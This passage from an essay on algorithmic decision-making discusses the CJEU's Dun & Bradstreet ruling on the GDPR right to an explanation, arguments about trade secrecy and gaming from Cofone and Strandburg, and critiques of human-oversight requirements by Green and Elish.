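For now, the strongest right to an explanation in the EU comes from the GDPR, which lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the phone company had refused her as a poor risk. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after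 hers, so that she could check whether Dun & Bradstreet was telling the truth.

The CJEU took a position between the two. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" concisely and in a way that is easy to understand, even if they are complex. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be intelligible to her. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

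Our bank would therefore not meet its duty by sending the applicant its formula. It could tell her that it would have lent to her if she had missed one payment instead of two, which would have made her score 0.12, or if her debts had taken 33% of her income instead of 40%. If one of the missed payments was really the holiday error, she would know that correcting it would reverse the decision.

An explanation of this kind is a functional interpretation, so a bank can produce one without examining the inside of its model, even if the model has billions of parameters. Such explanations are weak because many changes would usually have reversed a decision, and the company picks which to mention. A bank whose model relied heavily on postcodes could tell a refused applicant about her debts and leave out that she would have got the loan at an address two streets away. The requirement to explain what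 the bank actually applied should rule this out, but she would have to suspect the omission first. An outside agency can tell her how her score would have changed, but it may not know the bank's threshold, in which case it can't tell her whether the bank would have lent.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that a country can't fix the outcome in advance like this. A company that claims a secret has to show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The company therefore no longer decides whether its own claim is valid, but the applicant now depends on a regulator with the time and expertise to examine it.

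These rights are also slow to enforce. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information, but the company gave her nothing further, and the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the decision. Few people would persist over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

### Who benefits from secrecy

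Courts can weigh a claim of secrecy better if they know what the organisation stands to gain from it. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of her own, and the other person can't easily watch what she does. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) apply this idea to organisations that make important decisions about people, which they regard as agents of the public to varying degrees. An organisation might choose an inaccurate measure because it is cheap, and then keep it secret because it is embarrassing. The public cannot distinguish this from legitimate secrecy without some disclosure.

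One common defence of secrecy is that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of this only under four conditions. The system must use an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure. The disclosure must concern something people can change. Changing it must be worth the cost to them. And the change must improve their result without making them any more deserving of it. For our bank, the risk varies a lot with what it discloses:

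| What the bank discloses | Could an applicant game it? |
| --- | --- |
| Missed payments count against her | Hardly, because paying on time makes her a better risk |
| A long credit history counts in her favour | No, she can't acquire one quickly |
| She would have got the loan with debts at 33% of income | Perhaps, by moving a debt into a relative's name for a month |
| Refusal and default rates for different groups | No |

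The gaming defence therefore has some force against the kind of explanation the CJEU recommended. But the bank could deal with most of the risk by checking for recently transferred debts. The defence is more persuasive for tax audits, where a published rule could show people how much income they can hide. Even there, the tax office could disclose the rule to an independent auditor.

The argument that disclosure would let people game the system looks weak in some cases. New York City assigns children to schools using priority rules and random numbers, and officials have cited both gaming and trade secrecy as reasons not to disclose the process to parents. Parents can't change a random number, though they might adjust their list of preferred schools if they knew more about the rules.

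Trade secrecy is easier to justify in a competitive market, where a company that spends heavily on a new scoring method may never recover the money if rivals can copy the method at once. Cofone and Strandburg accept this, but argue that the reasoning fails where a government agency builds its own system with public money. It is also weak where an agency pays a supplier to build a system to order, because the price already covers the development. It is strongest for products that a supplier develops at its own expense and sells to many customers.

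Even in that case, trade-secret protection may last too long. The law lets competitors work out a secret by inventing the same thing independently or by taking the product apart. A rival can buy an engine and dismantle it. To reconstruct a bank's lending model, it would need thousands of refusal letters from the bank's customers or the bank's repayment records, and it can't get either. The secret may therefore last longer than the company needs to recover its costs. Secrecy may also help worse products succeed if buyers can't judge quality. An agency, for example, may use a scoring system for years without finding out how good it is.

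Organisations also argue that a model is too complicated to explain. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the organisations chose the model, and can disclose its training data, goals and error rates no matter how complicated it is.

Their remedy begins with disclosing how often a system makes each kind of mistake and how its decisions fall across groups, since these figures reveal no secrets. If the mistakes are mostly of one kind, or one group fares much worse, the organisation would have to explain why or disclose more. Regulators, auditors and the public could each receive different information. A court divided disclosure in this way in the nH Predict case, when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies and training documents but not source code.

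Cofone and Strandburg's argument is easiest to accept for welfare offices and courts. It is harder to apply to lenders, because a bank can only estimate how many good customers it turned away, and would probably choose the assumptions behind the estimate itself. A private lender might also deny that it is the public's agent and say that it answers to its shareholders. A strong motive for secrecy isn't proof of misconduct, which is presumably why Cofone and Strandburg propose a presumption that an organisation can rebut.

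### Whom to blame and whom to appeal to

Requiring a human decider may do harm even if the law defines one carefully. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed tools. For example, a welfare agency whose fraud model is often wrong can tell critics that a caseworker makes the final decision, and then face less pressure to show that the model is good enough to use.

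Green's claim about people's abilities is somewhat too sweeping. The screeners in Allegheny County, for example, corrected many scores that were too low. But Polish clerks hardly ever changed a profile, and their formal power to do so made the system look more humane than it was. Green's point about legitimacy holds even if oversight works in some places, as long as an agency can claim the benefit of oversight without checking whether it works.

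He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it, before they put it into service. The public could then review the proposal. This would place the burden of proof on the agency, much as Cofone and Strandburg would for secrecy.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human overseer of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish argues that automation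 also contributed, because it left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

A loan officer with 32 seconds for each file could end up in the same position. The GDPR gives her some protection, because its duties fall on the organisation that controls the data, not the employee who signs. The SCHUFA ruling extended them to the company that calculates the score. But her employer can still discipline her, and a doctor who approves a wrong recommendation may face a complaint to the licensing body.

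Removing the named person would solve Elish's problem but would disadvantage the applicant somewhat. She needs to be able to tell someone that a payment was late only because of a public holiday, which isn't in the model's inputs. That person can give a reason, and a manager or judge can later hold the bank to it. The GDPR reflects this need by letting people ask for human intervention even when an automated decision is lawful.

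The two positions are compatible if the law treats blame and appeal separately. The bank can stay liable for its model, its threshold and the time it allows for each file, while a named officer hears the applicant's objection. That officer needs the power to correct the record and reverse the refusal, because an officer who can only repeat the score cannot fix a mistake.
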